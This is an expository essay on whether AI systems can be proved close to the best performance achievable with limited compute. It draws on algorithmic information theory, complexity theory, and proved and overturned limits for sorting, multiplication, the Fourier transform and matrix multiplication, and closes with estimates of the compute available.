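AIXI and Solomonoff induction assume unlimited compute, and researchers disagree about whether they are useful for understanding machines with limited compute. Genewein and colleagues think they are, because a theoretical maximum applies to any system, while predictions extrapolated from today's systems may fail if ASI turns out to be very different. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which also doesn't explain how to build a modern engine. They also suggest that training a large model to predict text can be seen as a limited version of the ideal predictor that improves with scale, but they say the case that this method can reach ASI is incomplete.

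Chess offers some support. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how an unlimited machine could play perfectly by examining every line of play, and how a limited one could play reasonably well by looking a few moves ahead and estimating who was winning. Describing the perfect player made clear what the practical program was approximating. But Shannon's shortened search could run on a real machine, whereas AIXItl is far too slow to be practical even for tiny programs.

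*Against strong bayesianism* argues that an "idealised version" of reasoning may be a completely different kind of thing from reasoning itself. Its example is a giant lookup table that stores the best action for every possible situation over a million years, called Blockhead after the philosopher Ned Block. Blockhead would behave like an ideal superintelligence, but studying it would teach us little about thinking, because it doesn't think. The essay objects similarly to Solomonoff induction, which in effect simulates every possible universe.

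Imitating the ideal can also make a limited reasoner worse. An ideal reasoner considers every hypothesis, but a detective who considers 10,000 hypotheses in an hour has about a third of a second for each. According to the essay, some habits people associate with the ideal, such as starting from base rates, are useful, but each should be judged on its own merits.

In the comments, a reader replies by comparing AIXI to the Carnot engine, an imaginary heat engine with the highest possible efficiency. Knowing its equations won't by itself improve a car's engine, but the ideal can still be a useful target. The comparison is good, but engineers can calculate the Carnot engine's limit, and nobody can calculate AIXI's score in the same way. For example, an engine working between 600 and 300 kelvins can't turn more than 50% of its heat into work. The Carnot engine also reaches its limit only by running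 infinitely slowly, so an engineer who needs power has to accept lower efficiency.

Blockhead is a problem for bounded optimality too, because the best program for a fixed benchmark is a lookup table. A strict size limit and a large supply of new tasks force the best program to compute its answers instead of looking them up. Russell and Subramanian accept that the best program may be neither elegant nor illuminating. They also suspect that designs for unlimited compute are poor starting points for real machines, even with shortcuts added later, though they call this unproven.

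*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises a problem that faster computers wouldn't solve. The theory of AIXI defines rationality using an agent much bigger than its environment. Real agents are small parts of the world they are trying to understand, so they can't hold a complete model of it, and a theory of good reasoning for them has to work without one.

Philosophers have a similar dispute about standards for belief. Jennifer Carr defended ideal standards in 2022, and David Thorstad defended bounded ones in 2024. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* describes both positions and argues that probabilities a computer could calculate are the right standard for limited agents. This standard removes the incomputable part of the ideal, but a calculation that takes 10^300 steps is still computable, so limited agents may still be far from able to meet it.

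Encryption shows how far the compute limit can fall below the ideal. Many encrypted messages are safe only because nobody can factor a large number quickly. Hutter points out that AIXI could easily decrypt them, since the public key contains all the necessary information and AIXI has unlimited compute. If factoring is as hard as most experts believe, AIXI would score nearly 100% on freshly made keys of sufficient length, while B(C) would be close to zero for any realistic compute budget. A program that failed every time would therefore be close to the compute limit despite being far from the ideal.

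The ideal is therefore an upper bound on B(C) for every budget, but it can be far above B(C). If a system scores close to the ideal, it must also be close to B(C). If it scores far below the ideal, the program could be bad, or the task could be one that no program can do with that much compute. Telling these apart requires a tighter upper bound on B(C), specific to that budget.

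## Why closeness to the limit cannot be proved in general

The score of any program that runs within the compute budget is a lower bound on B(C), the best score possible within that budget. If a system scores 70 on some tasks and another program scores 75 with the same compute, B(C) is at least 75 and the system's gap is at least 5 points. Anyone can confirm this by running both programs. An upper bound is much harder to prove, because it has to hold for every program the budget allows, including those nobody has written yet.

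Mathematicians have proved upper bounds for some simple tasks, but theorems from 1953 and 1974 rule out a general method for doing so when running time is unlimited. A general method does exist when running time is limited, but it appears to be far too slow to use.

### Why proofs about short descriptions run out

Gregory Chaitin's 1974 theorem concerns K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string x and stops. Any program that prints x and stops gives an upper limit on K(x), but lower limits are much harder to prove. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check. Chaitin proved that for any consistent formal system, there is a number L such that the system can't prove K(x) > L for any string x.

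The proof uses a program that checks every possible proof in turn until it finds one that ends in "K(x) > L" for some string x, then prints that x. The program consists of a fixed part, which checks proofs, and the number L. Suppose the fixed part takes 2,000 bits and L is 3,000. Writing 3,000 takes about 12 bits, so the whole program takes about 2,012 bits. If its search ever succeeded, it would print a string that had been proved to have no program of 3,000 bits or fewer. The formal system could then also prove the opposite, by following the program's run step by step. A consistent system can't prove both, so the search never succeeds.

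Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that L is often no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines. Stronger axioms can raise L, but every consistent system has such a number.

Yet nearly all strings have no description much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs to describe them all. Fewer than one n-bit string in 2^c has a description at least c bits shorter than itself. For a record of a million coin flips, the chance of a description at least 20 bits shorter is below one in a million. We can therefore be almost certain that a particular record has no description of 999,980 bits or fewer, but we can't prove that it has none as short as 10,000 bits.

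### What this means for prediction

A predictor can compress data by giving short codes to the symbols it assigns high probability. If its total loss on a file is a million bits, it can compress the file to about a million bits. A proof that no predictor could do much better on that file, counting the length of the predictor's program, would therefore prove that no description of the file is much shorter than a million bits. Chaitin's theorem rules out such a proof for any file that takes more than a few thousand bits to describe.

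Suppose the best known method compresses an encyclopedia to 100 million bytes, including the program that unpacks it. Someone who gets it down to 95 million has shown that the old method was at least 5 million bytes from the limit. If nobody improves on 95 million for ten years, people may suspect that the limit is near. But nobody can prove that the limit is higher than a few thousand bits, about the length of a paragraph.

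When we know the probabilities of a data source, however, Claude Shannon's information theory gives a lower limit on the average loss, called the entropy. For a fair coin, the entropy is one bit per flip. This doesn't conflict with Chaitin's theorem, which concerns one particular string, because Shannon's limit is an average over everything the source might produce. For most real data, including text, nobody knows the true probabilities.

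### Deciding what a program does

Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem applies to any property of a program's outputs that some programs have and others lack, such as playing perfect chess. Rice proved that no checker can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has the property.

Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program plays perfect chess. For any program P, we could write a new program that first runs P and then, if P stops, plays perfect chess. The new program plays perfect chess exactly when P stops, so we could use the checker to find out whether any given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this.

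In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues used Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can decide in general whether a machine is intelligent, or whether it will harm people. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes this. The theorem covers only what Fox calls semantic traits, meaning that if one program has the trait, so does every program with the same outputs. Speed isn't a semantic trait, since one program may take a second to produce an answer that takes another a century. Fox conjectures that every superintelligent machine has to work within some time limit, because it must beat people at activities that require speed, such as very fast chess. Adding useless loops could always slow such a machine until it no longer qualified, without changing its answers. If the conjecture is right, superintelligence isn't a semantic trait, Rice's theorem doesn't apply,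 and superintelligence "may well be decidable".

This is a weak conclusion, because traits outside Rice's theorem can be undecidable too. Fox proves that an undecidable semantic trait stays undecidable when a finite number of extra machines are added to it, since a checker for the new trait could decide the old one by storing a list of the exceptions. Nor can any checker decide for every program whether it always meets its time limit. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P for n steps when its input has n symbols. If P has stopped by then, the new program loops forever; otherwise it stops at once. The new program therefore always finishes promptly exactly when P never stops, and no checker can decide that for every P.

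Fox also stresses that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary machines. It rules out any single method that works for all programs, but someone may still be able to settle the question for a particular program. Developers choose what goes into their machines, so in principle they could design one along with a proof of how it behaves. This is much less realistic for neural networks. In *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow contrasts well-designed programs, whose workings people understood, with neural networks, which people can for the most part study only by looking at their inputs and outputs.

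Chaitin's theorem has no such exception. It rules out the proof for each particular string, however cleverly somebody chose the string.

### A time limit makes the question decidable

Both theorems depend on programs that may run forever. Once an examiner fixes the tasks, the program size and the number of operations, there are finitely many programs to consider, and each must stop when its budget runs out. In principle, the examiner could run them all and find B(C). Whether a system is within ε of the limit is then decidable, but only by trying an enormous number of programs.

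Computer scientists have studied a simple version of this problem. The time-bounded description length Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t depends on the length of x. For a 100-bit string, trying every program of up to 100 bits takes about 10^30 runs. At 10^18 runs per second, this would take about 40,000 years. Liu and Pass (2020) trace the problem of computing Kᵗ back to the 1960s, when researchers already thought it might require brute-force search (*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*).

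A short, fast program for x is still enough to prove that Kᵗ(x) is small, but nobody knows of any similarly compact evidence that would show, for strings in general, that Kᵗ(x) is large.

### The link to cryptography

Liu and Pass connect this problem to one-way functions, which are quick to compute but which no fast algorithm can reverse except with a tiny probability. An algorithm counts as fast here if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate one-way function, because factoring the product seems hard.

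"On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity" proves that one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is "mildly hard on average". Mildly hard means that, for some polynomial p, every fast algorithm gets Kᵗ(x) wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of all n-bit strings x, once n is large enough.

To show that this hardness gives a one-way function, Liu and Pass construct a function that takes a number ℓ and a string of bits. It runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps, then outputs ℓ and whatever the program printed. Anyone who could reverse this function could find a shortest program for a string x by looking for a 1-bit program that prints x, then a 2-bit program, and so on until they found one. So if Kᵗ is hard to compute, the function must be hard to reverse.

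The proof in the other direction uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random key into a longer string that no fast test can tell from coin flips. Anyone with a one-way function can build such a generator. Its outputs have short descriptions (the generator plus the key), while truly random strings almost never do. A fast and accurate way to compute Kᵗ would therefore tell the outputs from random strings. But an algorithm that is right about most strings could still be wrong about all the generator's outputs, because they are so rare. Liu and Pass solve this with a generator that stretches its key only slightly, so that its outputs make up a larger share of all strings.

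Answering "1,000" for every 1,000-bit string gets within about 20 bits of the truth for all but about one string in a million. The hard part is recognising the rare strings with a hidden pattern, which are the ones for which a much better predictor exists. Liu and Pass show that a fast algorithm that succeeded only slightly more often than this guess could break one-way functions.

*On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024) shows that one-way functions exist if and only if some kind of easily generated data is hard, on average, to compress to nearly its shortest possible description. If they exist, no fast compressor comes close to the shortest description on every kind of easily generated data.

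### Hardness that nobody has proved

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed list is easy, but nobody knows how to find one significantly faster than by trying all the groups. If P equals NP, a fast algorithm could find the shortest program that produces any given string within a time limit, which would make the gap much easier to measure.

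In that post, dated 3 December 2026, Fortnow calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics, now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, and he doesn't expect AI to settle it soon. AI has solved many related problems. In October, OpenAI published solutions to 372 major open problems, including a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best answers to certain puzzles. But Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) points out that none of these solutions brings P versus NP any closer. The unique games result limits fast algorithms only if P and NP differ.

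Some standard techniques provably can't settle whether P equals NP. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), by Gasarch, mentions an example based on oracles, imaginary devices that answer certain questions in a single step. P equals NP if every program has access to one particular oracle, but not if they all have access to a certain other one. An argument that would work with any oracle therefore can't settle the question.

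Without proofs, researchers have often relied on assumptions, and one of the most widely used was refuted in 2026. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n on-off switches to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three switches. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Anthropic and OpenAI independently refuted it in October. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary 18-page proof a month later.

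Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main term in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2 to a power proportional to

n · log log n / √(log n)

The factor that multiplies n shrinks towards zero, but very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and constants left out, it is about 1.05 for a thousand switches and still 0.66 for 10^30. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input any computer could store. The discovery therefore doesn't raise B(C) for any realistic budget.

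It did remove the support for many supposed limits. If the hypothesis had been true, for example, the obvious way to find a group of k mutual friends would have been essentially the best possible. Such consequences may still be true, as Fortnow notes, but they are open questions again because they no longer follow from an assumption that many researchers were willing to make.

Pebblebed's *“Intelligence” is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay on an investment firm's website, argues that discussions of superintelligence should start from hardness, because hard problems constrain every machine, however clever. It acknowledges that P ≠ NP is unproved but says that all serious researchers believe it. They may well be right, although what happened to the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a reason for caution about related beliefs. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would establish little about B(C)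 on ordinary tasks, because it would show only that no fast algorithm solves every case of certain problems as the cases grow. Fortnow's 2025 post notes that existing tools often solve or closely approximate the cases that arise in practice.

### A gigabyte from a 256-bit key

Encryption software can produce random-looking bits by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key. Suppose someone uses a random 256-bit key to fill a one-gigabyte file (8 billion bits) this way. A program only a few thousand bits long, containing the cipher and the key, can reproduce the file.

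Solomonoff's ideal predictor will therefore lose at most a few thousand bits on the whole file. It has unlimited compute, so it can in effect try all roughly 10^77 keys. After a few hundred bits of the file, almost certainly only one key still fits, and the predictor predicts nearly every later bit correctly.

A real predictor can't search through the keys, because even at 10^18 keys per second the search would take about 10^59 seconds, far longer than the age of the universe. If the cipher is secure, each new bit is as unpredictable as a coin flip to any predictor that can't break it, so the predictor's total loss will be about 8 billion bits. Any predictor that did noticeably better could be used as a test to tell the stream from random bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that if no fast test has an advantage greater than ε in telling the stream from coin flips, the best fast model's total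 loss is more than n − 2 − nε bits on average. With n at 8 billion and ε at one in a billion, that bound is 8 billion minus 10 bits.

| Quantity | Size in bits |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the key (Shannon's entropy) | 256 |
| Shortest program that prints the file | At most a few thousand |
| Shortest program that prints the file quickly | At most a few thousand |
| Average loss of the best fast predictor, over random keys | About 8 billion |

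The value in the third row is small despite the time limit because, for any particular file, there is a fast program with the right key built in. If examiners fix the file first and then take the best of all possible programs, that program will do best, just as a lookup table does on a fixed benchmark. The best possible loss is about 8 billion bits only if they choose the key after fixing the program.

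Suppose a predictor loses 8 billion bits on a random-looking gigabyte of unknown origin. If the file records coin flips, the predictor is almost certainly as good as any. If the file came from a cipher, a far better program exists, and anyone who has the 256-bit key can prove this by publishing it. Chaitin's theorem rules out a proof that the file has no such short description.

### Information for an observer with limited compute

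Finzi and colleagues use this example to argue that the amount of information in data depends on the observer's compute. They introduce a measure called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", for the structure that an observer with limited time can learn. Let T be the time limit, let |P| be the length of a program P that assigns probabilities to the possible data X, and let the program's loss be −log2 P(X), as before. The best program is then

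P* = argmin (|P| + average loss of P on X), over all programs P that run within time T

The epiplexity is the length of P*, which measures the patterns worth storing in a model. The time-bounded entropy is the average loss of P*, which measures what remains unpredictable. Coin flips have almost no epiplexity and maximal entropy. A simple repeating pattern such as 010101 has little of either. The output of a secure cipher has nearly the same values as coin flips, although a short program produces it.

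Limited compute can also make an observer learn more structure than went into making the data. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off, and some patterns of cells, called "gliders", travel across the grid. An observer with unlimited compute can run the rules, but one with less compute gains by learning what gliders are and how they move, which takes a longer description than the rules.

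The order of the data can also matter. Someone who sees two large primes and then their product learns nothing new from the product. If they see the product first and have too little compute to factor it, the primes are still almost completely unpredictable to them. With unlimited compute, the total information is the same in either order, apart from small corrections. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension*, a 2024 paper, cites a 1993 proof by Longpré and Mocas that this symmetry fails for time-bounded descriptions if one-way functions exist.

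Nobody can search all programs to find P*, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity with neural networks. Their simpler method adds up the gaps between a network's loss on each training token and its final loss. If the gap averages half a bit over a billion tokens, the estimate is 500 million bits. They repeat this for different network sizes and amounts of data, and keep the combination that gives the shortest total description for each compute budget. The estimates correlate with how well models perform on kinds of data they weren't trained on, and so may help developers choose training data.

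As evidence about the compute limit, though, the estimates have the same weakness as any record of the best program so far. Each network gives an upper bound on the shortest total description, and a better program could always lower it. Finzi and colleagues give Shannon's entropy as the general lower bound. For the gigabyte file, that bound is 256 bits, while the best fast predictor has a loss of about 8 billion bits.

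## Limits that were proved and limits that turned out wrong

There is no practical general way to prove that a program is close to the best possible, but mathematicians have done so for particular tasks. Sorting is the standard example. Suppose someone has ten boxes of different weights and wants to line them up by weight in as few weighings as possible, using a balance that shows only which of two boxes is heavier.

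### Sorting by comparison

Ten boxes can stand in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders. Each weighing has two possible results, so k weighings have at most 2^k combinations of results. If two different orders led to the same results, the sorter couldn't tell them apart and would get one of them wrong. A method that always works on n boxes therefore needs 2^k ≥ n!, or

k ≥ log2(n!)

For ten boxes, log2(10!) is about 21.8, so every method needs at least 22 weighings in the worst case. A method that Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published in 1959 never needs more than 22, so 22 is the exact minimum.

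The same argument gives an upper bound on B(C) for smaller budgets. With 21 weighings there are only 2,097,152 combinations of results, so no method, including those nobody has thought of yet, can correctly sort more than 58% of randomly shuffled sets of ten. With 22 weighings, B(C) is 100%.

| Boxes | Possible orders | Lower bound from log2(n!) | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 7 | 7 |
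| 10 | 3,628,800 | 22 | 22 |
| 11 | 39,916,800 | 26 | 26 |
| 12 | 479,001,600 | 29 | 30 |
| 13 | 6,227,020,800 | 33 | 34 |

For twelve boxes, the true minimum is 30 weighings, one more than the counting bound. There are fewer possible orders than the 536,870,912 combinations of results that 29 weighings allow, so counting alone doesn't rule out 29. But every weighing would have to split the remaining orders almost evenly, and no strategy can do this all the way through. Mark Wells established this in 1965 with an exhaustive computer search, which meant that the Ford-Johnson method was already optimal for twelve boxes. Until then, people knew only that it was at most one weighing above the minimum.

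For twenty years, no known method could sort boxes with fewer comparisons than the Ford-Johnson method. In 1979, Glenn Manacher found one that uses fewer for some larger collections.

The bound also covers only methods that work by comparing. Sorting a million tickets this way takes at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. But if the tickets are numbered 1 to 1,000,000, a clerk can put each one straight into a numbered slot and finish in a million steps. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the clerk never compares one ticket with another.

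### Games with a known perfect result

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. They first computed the result of all of the roughly 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They then searched forward from the start of the game until the lines they needed reached those positions. They could skip most positions because showing that a player can avoid losing requires only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. In 2023, Hiroki Takizawa published a similar proof that perfect play in Othello also leads to a draw.

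A program that follows such a proof can't lose, but if the score V(p) is the average result against human players, it may still score below B(C). For example, it might play for a draw in a position where setting a trap would have beaten most opponents.

Chess players have a more detailed record for the end of the game, called an endgame tablebase, which lists the correct result of every position with only a few pieces left. Programmers build it backwards from every checkmate. They find the positions where one move leads to checkmate, then the positions where every move leads to one of those, and so on. Since 2018, tablebases have covered all positions with up to seven pieces, counting both kings.

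With such a table, anyone can measure how far each of a program's moves falls short of perfect play. A king and rook can always force checkmate against a lone king within 16 moves if the side with the rook moves first and doesn't lose it at once. If a program starts from one of the hardest positions and takes 21 moves against perfect defence, it has wasted five, and the table shows which moves caused the delay. In other endings, the table shows the move that turned a win into a draw.

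In 1983, Ken Thompson used such a table to show that two bishops nearly always beat a knight, although the win can take up to 66 moves. Chess authorities had believed for more than a century that the knight could usually hold a draw, thanks to a defensive position that Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published in 1851.

Full chess has far too many positions for a table, probably more than 10^44, so programs have only ratings based on their results against each other. In the usual Elo system, a player with a lead of D points has an expected score of

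1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player with a 400-point Elo lead is expected to score about 91% against the lower-rated opponent. Adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating wouldn't change any prediction, and no point on the scale marks perfect play. If two top programs draw 98 games out of 100, they may both be nearly perfect, or they may share the same blind spots. Years of matches between Go programs didn't reveal the weakness in KataGo.

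Even a tablebase measures only how far a program is from perfect play. If the program runs on a slow chip, it can be closer to the best play possible with that chip's compute than to perfect play.

### Multiplying in fewer than n log n steps

Most programs perform tasks that have no such table, and for these people have often relied on what experts believe. The long multiplication taught in schools takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers. According to Scientific American's *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*, mathematicians believed for millennia that no method could be faster, until a 23-year-old student proved them wrong in 1960.

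The student was Anatoly Karatsuba, and his trick works even on two-digit numbers. To multiply 23 by 41, the school method uses four small products, while Karatsuba's uses three: 2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 1 = 3, and (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) = 25. Subtracting the first two from the third gives 14, the number of tens, so the answer is 800 + 140 + 3 = 943. Applying the trick repeatedly to n-digit numbers reduces the number of steps from n² to about n^1.585. For numbers with a million digits, that is roughly 3 billion steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors.

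In 1971, Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that about n log n steps would be enough to multiply two n-digit numbers. Harvey and van der Hoeven confirmed this half a century later in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. A mathematician told Communications of the ACM that the field had reached "what people believe is the truth", but nobody had proved that fewer steps were impossible.

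On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that needs fewer. Its running time on n-bit numbers is at most proportional to

n · (log n)^(1 − ε), with ε = 2^(−182)

Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, writes that n log n was "widely believed to be optimal". He adds that most of the other surprising results in the same release had at least been "supposed to be true", but this one hadn't.

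The saving is tiny for any number a person could write down. For numbers with 10^80 bits, about one for each atom in the observable universe, it is roughly one step in 10^54, again ignoring constant factors. Harvey still considers it an enormous improvement, because a fixed power of log n eventually outgrows everything researchers had gained since 1971. That is correct for large enough n, but only the saving at sizes a real machine can handle affects B(C) on that machine.

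*What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth, 2026), a walk-through by the programmer Vitalik Buterin, explains where the speedup comes from. Fast multiplication treats the digits of each number as a signal and takes its Fourier transform, which splits the signal into frequencies. Multiplying the two transformed signals point by point and transforming back gives the product once the digits are carried. A faster Fourier transform therefore makes multiplication faster. The new algorithm arranges the signal in a block with many dimensions, whose sides have different prime lengths, and transforms it in all directions at once. Many of the small steps then combine into simpler calculations called Walsh transforms, and doing a huge batch of those together takes slightly less computation than doing them one at a time.

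Buterin calls such algorithms "galactic", meaning that they are faster only on inputs larger than anyone will ever need. The n log n algorithm already had this problem. *integer multiplication in nlogn time* (2019) notes that its running-time estimates apply only to numbers with at least 2^(1729^12) bits. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, likewise knew of no direct practical use for the October results.

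Harvey suggests the name "exponent of integer multiplication" for the smallest power of log n needed in the bound on the number of steps. His definition allows any value down to 0, at which the number of steps would grow hardly faster than the length of the numbers. The old limit no longer holds, and the October algorithm doesn't establish a new one.

### The Fourier transform, with a matching proof

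The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, is used in MRI scanners and mobile phones. It takes about N log N operations for N samples. In 1973, Jacques Morgenstern proved that this count is essentially the best possible for circuits that use no constants larger than 1.

Morgenstern proved his limit by tracking volume. Each operation, or gate, in these circuits forms a weighted sum of two available numbers. With weights no larger than 1, a gate can at most double the largest volume that any N of the available numbers span. The full Fourier transform of N samples multiplies volume by N^(N/2), so the circuit needs at least (N/2) · log2 N gates. For 1,024 samples, that minimum is 5,120 gates, and the standard FFT uses 10,240. The FFT is therefore within a factor of two of the limit under Morgenstern's restriction.

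A gate that multiplies by a million can stretch the volume far more, so the argument fails once larger constants are allowed. Whether they actually help remained unknown until 24 November 2026, when OpenAI published the answer for linear circuits with any constants. As Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains, such a circuit needs at least a constant times

N · √(log N)

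gates, and N · (log N)^(1/2 + ε) gates are enough for any ε above zero, however small. The proof checker Lean has verified both halves. When a blogger rebuilt the proof and deliberately changed the exponent in the statement from 1/2 to 1/3, the check rejected it.

Before this, improvements had been tiny. In *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, Yao and Liu (2026) reduced the exponent of the logarithm from 1 to about 0.99698, in a model that also counts the work of handling arrays. This saving of 0.0030201659 beat the previous one by 5.9 billionths. They also calculated that the construction they used fails its key test at 0.003020166. In the linear-circuit model, the true saving is one half, over 160 times as large, although Yao and Liu's figures alone might have suggested that the limit was near.

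The new theorem gives the growth rate, but not an exact gate count for any particular size. Maier uses the example of a million samples, where log N is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5. Even a perfect implementation could then save a factor of at most four to five, before counting constant factors, and OpenAI's paper gives no explicit constants for its faster circuits. The model also leaves out moving data and fetching it from memory, which take most of the time in real FFT software.

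Converting a limit from one model of computation to another can make it useless. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) describes a proof that, for one explicitly defined function on strings of bits, the number of gates must grow faster than the length of the input. This doesn't by itself imply a similar limit on the running time of an ordinary step-by-step machine, because the standard conversion turns t steps into about t log t gates. For an input of N bits, a minimum of N√(log N) gates would therefore guarantee only about N/√(log N) steps, fewer than it takes to read the input.

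### Experts who were too hopeful

Experts had overestimated the minimum number of operations needed to multiply two numbers, but many underestimated the minimum for multiplying two matrices. The product of two n-by-n matrices has n² entries, so computing it takes at least about n² operations. By 2024, researchers had lowered the exponent from the 2.81 of Strassen's method to about 2.371. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues expressing "extreme confidence" that the true exponent was 2.

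The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, or 2.25. OpenAI proved in October that this exponent is achievable and in November that nothing lower is. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that between the two proofs, three mathematicians showed that the October type of argument couldn't get below 9/4. This was a barrier for one method, like the barrier Yao and Liu calculated for their own method in the Fourier case. The barrier turned out to be the true limit in the matrix case but was far from it in the Fourier case, and nobody could have told this from the barriers alone.

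This result includes a lower bound for each size. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, that is about 3 million, while Strassen's method uses 282 million multiplications. The true minimum at that size is therefore known only to within a factor of 95, even though mathematicians now know the exponent exactly.

### Linear programming

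Linear programming finds the best plan when the goal and all the constraints are weighted sums. A bakery might use it to decide how many loaves and cakes to make with limited flour and oven time. Since 1979, computer scientists have had a method whose running time is bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. But Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the number of arithmetic operations it performs can grow with the number of digits in the data. Changing a price from 3.1 to 3.14159265 could require more operations, even though the bakery has the same products and constraints.

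A strongly polynomial algorithm avoids this, because its number of arithmetic operations depends only on how many variables and constraints there are. *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs* (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2023) gives one for problems with at most two non-zero entries in each row, or in each column, of the table of constraints. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists an algorithm for all linear programs among the results that OpenAI released on 24 November. That algorithm shows that a certain amount of computation is enough, but not that a much faster algorithm is impossible, so the distance to the limit is still unknown.

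The same release included a proof of a limit on the simplex method, the classic way to solve these problems. The possible plans form a many-sided solid, and the method moves along its edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best plan. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that there is always a route whose length is bounded by a fixed polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. Huiberts recalls that researchers disagreed about it and that most wouldn't have bet either way. OpenAI proved the conjecture false, so whichever polynomial is chosen, even the shortest route exceeds it on some problems.

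But the limit applies only to methods that stay exactly on the corners. Working software often shifts the constraints slightly, and Huiberts and her colleagues had already shown that a simplex method with such shifts runs in polynomial time. Huiberts also quotes an AI system's estimate that the smallest solid in OpenAI's disproof has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, far more than any practical problem has.

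### How far these cases generalise

Most of the conjectures that OpenAI settled in October turned out as specialists expected, if Harvey's impression is right, so a list of overturned beliefs makes experts look worse than they are. But a belief that no faster method exists often rests only on people's failure to find one, and several prominent beliefs about speed, including the Exponential Time Hypothesis, were overturned within two months. Aaronson had doubted that the matrix multiplication exponent was 2 because he saw no strong argument for it, though he had no strong argument against it either. The same doubt is sensible when someone claims that an AI system is near its limit because experts can't imagine a better one.

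A proof is much stronger evidence of a limit, provided its model matches the machine in question. For sorting, that depends on whether the machine can only compare items, and for the Fourier transform, on the size of the constants and whether memory use is unrestricted.

The tasks with proved limits also differ from most thinking in having complete rules and answers that are correct for everyone. Designing a drug trial or negotiating a ceasefire has no complete list of permitted moves, and people disagree about what a perfect result would be. A cheap laptop can already sort ten items in 22 comparisons and play a five-piece chess ending perfectly. Its gap on those tasks is zero, but we can infer almost nothing from that about how well the same laptop could negotiate if it ran the best possible program.

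## How much compute is available, and how far from its limit AI systems are

A laptop has a definite amount of compute, but the budget C for a system that might be called superintelligent depends on what "available" means. Different readings give budgets that differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

### From one chip to the limits of physics

"Available" compute could mean the compute of one chip, one training run, everything a company can use, all the AI chips in the world, or the most that physics allows. Analysts often count chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* explains that this unit compares a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations with that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second.

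| Reading | Example | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | An H100 | 6 × 10^22 per year |
| One training run | Grok 4, a model from xAI | 5 × 10^26 in total |
| One company | OpenAI at the end of 2025, with 1.7 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 per year |
| The world | 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025 | 10^30 per year |
| Physics | A one-gigawatt computer at Landauer's limit, explained below | 10^36 per year |

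The yearly totals for chips assume that every chip runs at peak speed all year, which real chips don't. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was Grok 4's. A single H100 would need about 8,000 years to perform that many operations. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known data centre, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and would need about two days at peak speed.

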